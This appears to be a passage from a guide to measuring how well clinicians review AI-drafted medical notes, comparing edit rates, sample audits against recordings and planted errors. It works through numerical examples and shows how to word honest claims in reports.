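A service that has counted its edits, audited a sample and seeded errors has three sets of results, and they will probably disagree. Suppose an outpatient service signs 10,000 AI-drafted notes in a quarter, and its doctors change 1,500 of them, an edit rate of 15%. Its audit is the earlier 400-pair example, in which p was 12%, d was 58% and R was 5%.

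Over the whole quarter, about 1,200 drafts had an error. The doctors corrected 700 of those and signed the other 500 with the error still in place. They edited 1,500 drafts in all, so the remaining 800 edits, a little over half, changed something other than an error. Those 800 came from the 9,300 drafts in which nobody corrected an error, a rate of 8.6%.

The service could not have found that split by reading the edits. When Guo and colleagues coded 713 edits at Irvine, 40% involved a test, procedure or order and 27% involved a medication. Edits like these can correct errors, but they can also serve other purposes. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues about making sure the history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy, because insurers want to see that before they approve an operation.

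### When reviewers catch more seeded errors than real ones

The service also seeded 100 errors, and its doctors caught 85. If they caught real errors at the same rate, they would have missed 15% of the 1,200 flawed drafts and signed 180 notes with an error still in them, but the audit implies that they signed 500.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. The 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91% for the seeded catch rate and from about 44% to 71% for the audited correction rate. Auditors overlooking many errors that the doctors had fixed would not fully explain the gap either. Even if all 1,500 edits had corrected an error, the doctors would have fixed 1,500 of 2,000 flawed drafts, or 75%, which is still below the seeded interval. This is one of the few conclusions that can be drawn from the edit rate alone.

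The seeded errors may have been too easy to catch. The service can check by sorting the audited errors by type. Suppose 22 of the 48 flawed drafts had a wrong detail and doctors corrected 19 of them (86%), while the other 26 had an omission and doctors corrected nine (35%). If all the seeded errors were wrong details, the two methods agree about those, and the gap comes entirely from omissions, which the service never seeded.

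Another possibility is that the auditors applied a stricter standard than the doctors would. Suppose 20 of the 48 flawed drafts had a serious error and doctors corrected 17 of those (85%), but corrected only 11 of the 28 with a minor one. If the seeded errors were all serious, they would then have predicted quite well how often doctors correct serious errors. The estimate of 500 would still be right under the written standard, but a safety committee would care more about the three signed notes in the sample that kept a serious error. Scaled up, that is about 75 notes in the quarter, though with only three cases the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 220. Mixing unlabelled seeded drafts into the auditors' pile would show how they grade the same errors.

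The doctors may also have been more alert during the seeding, which matters if the audited notes date from before it began. A jump in the edit rate on unseeded drafts in the week the programme started, say from 11% to 15%, would suggest that doctors had begun to check more closely, or at least to change more. If the audit and the seeding covered the same weeks, the doctors were equally alert for both, and this explanation fails unless they had learned to recognise the seeds.

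The service should use the audit's figure of 500 to estimate how many flawed notes patients and colleagues now rely on, because the auditors looked at real notes. The true number is probably a little higher, since auditors miss errors too. The seeded catch rate is better for comparisons over time or between two versions of a tool, and it is fairly good evidence that most of the doctors were reading their drafts. It should not be used to estimate how many errors remain in the notes unless an audit has shown that doctors catch real errors at the same rate.

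Company auditors have long kept these questions apart. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)*, a British auditing standard, they check the accounts for misstatements and separately test the controls that are supposed to catch them. Finding misstatements can show that a control isn't working, but finding none is not evidence that it works. Similarly, a service that finds no errors in its signed notes can't credit its doctors, because the drafts may already have been accurate. Seeding is most useful when the drafts contain too few natural errors to test the doctors.

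### What a low edit rate can mean

The table takes an edit rate of 15% and shows how the reading changes with the audit.

| What the audit finds | Example at an edit rate of 15% | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Few drafts with errors | p = 2%, R = 1% | The drafts were accurate by the chosen standard. A sample of 400 would contain about eight flawed drafts, too few to judge the reviewers. |
| Many drafts with errors, most of them corrected, few other edits | p = 60%, d = 90% | Impossible. Reviewers would have had to edit at least 54% of the drafts. |
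| Many drafts with errors, few of them corrected | p = 60%, R = 45% | Reviewers signed most of the errors. |
| No audit | p and R unknown | The share of signed documents with an error could be anything from 0% to 100%. |

The second row is impossible because reviewers can't correct more drafts than they edit. If 60% of drafts are flawed and reviewers edit 15% of all drafts, they can have corrected at most a quarter of the flawed ones. The share of signed documents with a retained error is therefore at least p − E, however many of the edits were for style. An organisation that hears its drafts are often wrong should worry about a low edit rate.

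The outpatient service falls between the first and third rows. Most of its drafts were right, and its doctors signed about two in five of the flawed ones without correcting them, so both of the usual explanations are partly true there.

### Why an organisation should keep counting

Edit rates are easy to collect and cover every document. Physicians at Davis took a median of 38 seconds per note to complete the survey from Taylor and colleagues, but the group concedes that the need for human review might make it hard to use for long-term monitoring. An audit against recordings takes far longer per note, and few services will run one every week.

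A manager should investigate any sudden change in the edit rate. If the service's edit rate dropped from 15% to 4% while 12% of drafts still had an error, at least 8% of its signed notes would be flawed, up from 5%. The drop could also mean that the program had improved, so the manager should ask whether the vendor has changed anything and check a fresh sample. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which is a good reason not to depend on the vendor's own edit figures.

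Reviewers who never edit are also worth checking. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, the 175 clinicians who made moderate changes left only 5.5% of note sections untouched, so the four who left almost everything alone were unusual. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, recommends treating a physician who stops editing as a warning sign instead of a productivity gain. A lack of edits is a sensible reason to check a physician's notes, but it does not by itself show a problem with them.

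According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), Britain's data protection regulator similarly wants monitoring reports on automated decisions to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. An audit of a flagged reviewer's documents can help show whether they did.

### Using edits to choose what to audit

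Suppose that next quarter 1,000 of the service's 10,000 notes come from doctors who change almost nothing. The auditors check 200 of those notes and 200 of the other 9,000. They find a retained error in 24 of the first 200 (12%) and 8 of the second 200 (4%).

An organisation that uses edit rates to target its audit has to weight each group's results by that group's share of all documents, as with the medication notes earlier. In that example, weighting gives about 480 flawed notes, or 4.8% of the total, whereas pooling the two samples without weighting would give 8%. The organisation also has to keep sampling every group, including the heavily edited documents, because it can't estimate the share of flawed documents in a group it hasn't sampled.

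The auditors found flaws in 24 of the 200 notes (12%) from the doctors with low edit rates. That is the rate we would expect if their drafts were as good as everyone else's and they had corrected nothing. If the auditors had found only two flawed notes, better drafts would be the likelier explanation for the low edit rates.

Reviewers will learn what triggers an audit. If signing unedited drafts does, some reviewers will change a word in each draft, and the edit rate will lose what value it had as a signal. Choosing a large part of the audit sample at random limits this problem.

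Software can also sort edits for the auditors, provided that people check its work. *Actionable Feedback* used this method to estimate how many of 30,000 notes had unsupported edits. An AI model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers read a random 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate of 45.6%. The method is sound, but 20 notes is a small sample for an estimate covering 30,000. The true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any notes that the model should have flagged but didn't.

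### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers the drafts and reviewers of one period. A new model can change the number and kind of errors in the drafts, so it calls for a new audit and probably new seeded errors. New users may check drafts more or less carefully than the volunteers in a pilot did. A new type of document, such as a discharge summary where the service previously drafted only visit notes, can change the errors, how carefully people review, and the evidence auditors need.

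Under the FRC standard, a company auditor who wants to rely on an earlier test of a control first has to find out whether anything significant has changed since, and staff turnover is one of the things to consider. The auditor has to test the control again if something relevant has changed, and at least every third audit even if nothing has. That can mean a gap of three years, which is much too long for a drafting program that its vendor may update several times a year.

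In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise American hospitals to set up channels for vendors to report model updates that might need an unplanned check. They think periodic checks are enough for tools that only help with documentation, and recommend more frequent ones for tools that inform clinical decisions. Visit notes don't fit that division well, because the next doctor will use a note's medication list to make a decision.

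A hospital can respond to an update only if it knows about it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to the heads of English hospital trusts, says contracts should include the right to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The letter also says that some programs that only transcribe and summarise conversations for a clinician to review will not count as medical devices. For those products, a hospital's own audits presumably matter more.

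Between full audits, a service could check 100 pairs a quarter. If five of the 100 signed notes had a retained error, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%. A check of that size would probably catch a jump from 5% to 20%, but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

### What a report can claim

Kang and Zhang (2026), who work at Knowtex, a company that sells clinical AI, report in *KnowBench* that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text the company's program drafted, over more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties. They call this figure effort reduction, and write that it "is not correctness" and that a reader can't tell from it whether clinicians kept substantive content or boilerplate they never meant to edit.

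The measure also leaves out additions. If a draft omits a patient's chest pain and the doctor writes it in, the program still scores 100%. Kang and Zhang would capture additions in a separate completeness measure, which they withhold. They propose comparing retention with the time clinicians spend reviewing, since high retention with almost no review time would suggest rubber-stamping, but they report no review times. Knowtex's own quality team audits samples of signed notes, but those results are unpublished. The published evidence therefore covers how much text clinicians left in place, but not whether that text was true.

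With edits alone, the outpatient service could write:

> Between April and June, clinicians signed 10,000 AI-drafted notes and changed 1,500 (15%) before signing. We have not measured how many drafts or signed notes contained errors.

The 85% figure should be reported as the share of drafts "signed unchanged", which is what happened. Nobody established whether those drafts "needed no changes", and "accepted" is risky because it suggests that a clinician considered the text and approved it.

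An audit allows a claim about errors:

Auditors who had not signed the notes checked a random sample of 400 against the visit recordings and patient records, using our written definition of an error. They found an error in 12% of the drafts, and 5% of the signed notes still contained one (95% interval 3.3% to 7.6%). Clinicians had corrected 28 of the 48 flawed drafts. The auditors may have missed some errors.

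With both the audit and the seeded errors, the service could add:

Clinicians caught 85 of the 100 wrong doses, names and dates that we planted in other drafts. They corrected real errors less often, so we use the planted ones to track changes in checking over time, not to estimate how many errors remain.

If the two rates had agreed, the service could also have claimed that its clinicians correct most errors of the kinds it planted. It would still have needed the audit to say how many flawed notes it had signed. Any of these statements should include the program's version, because someone reading them a year later may be using a different one.
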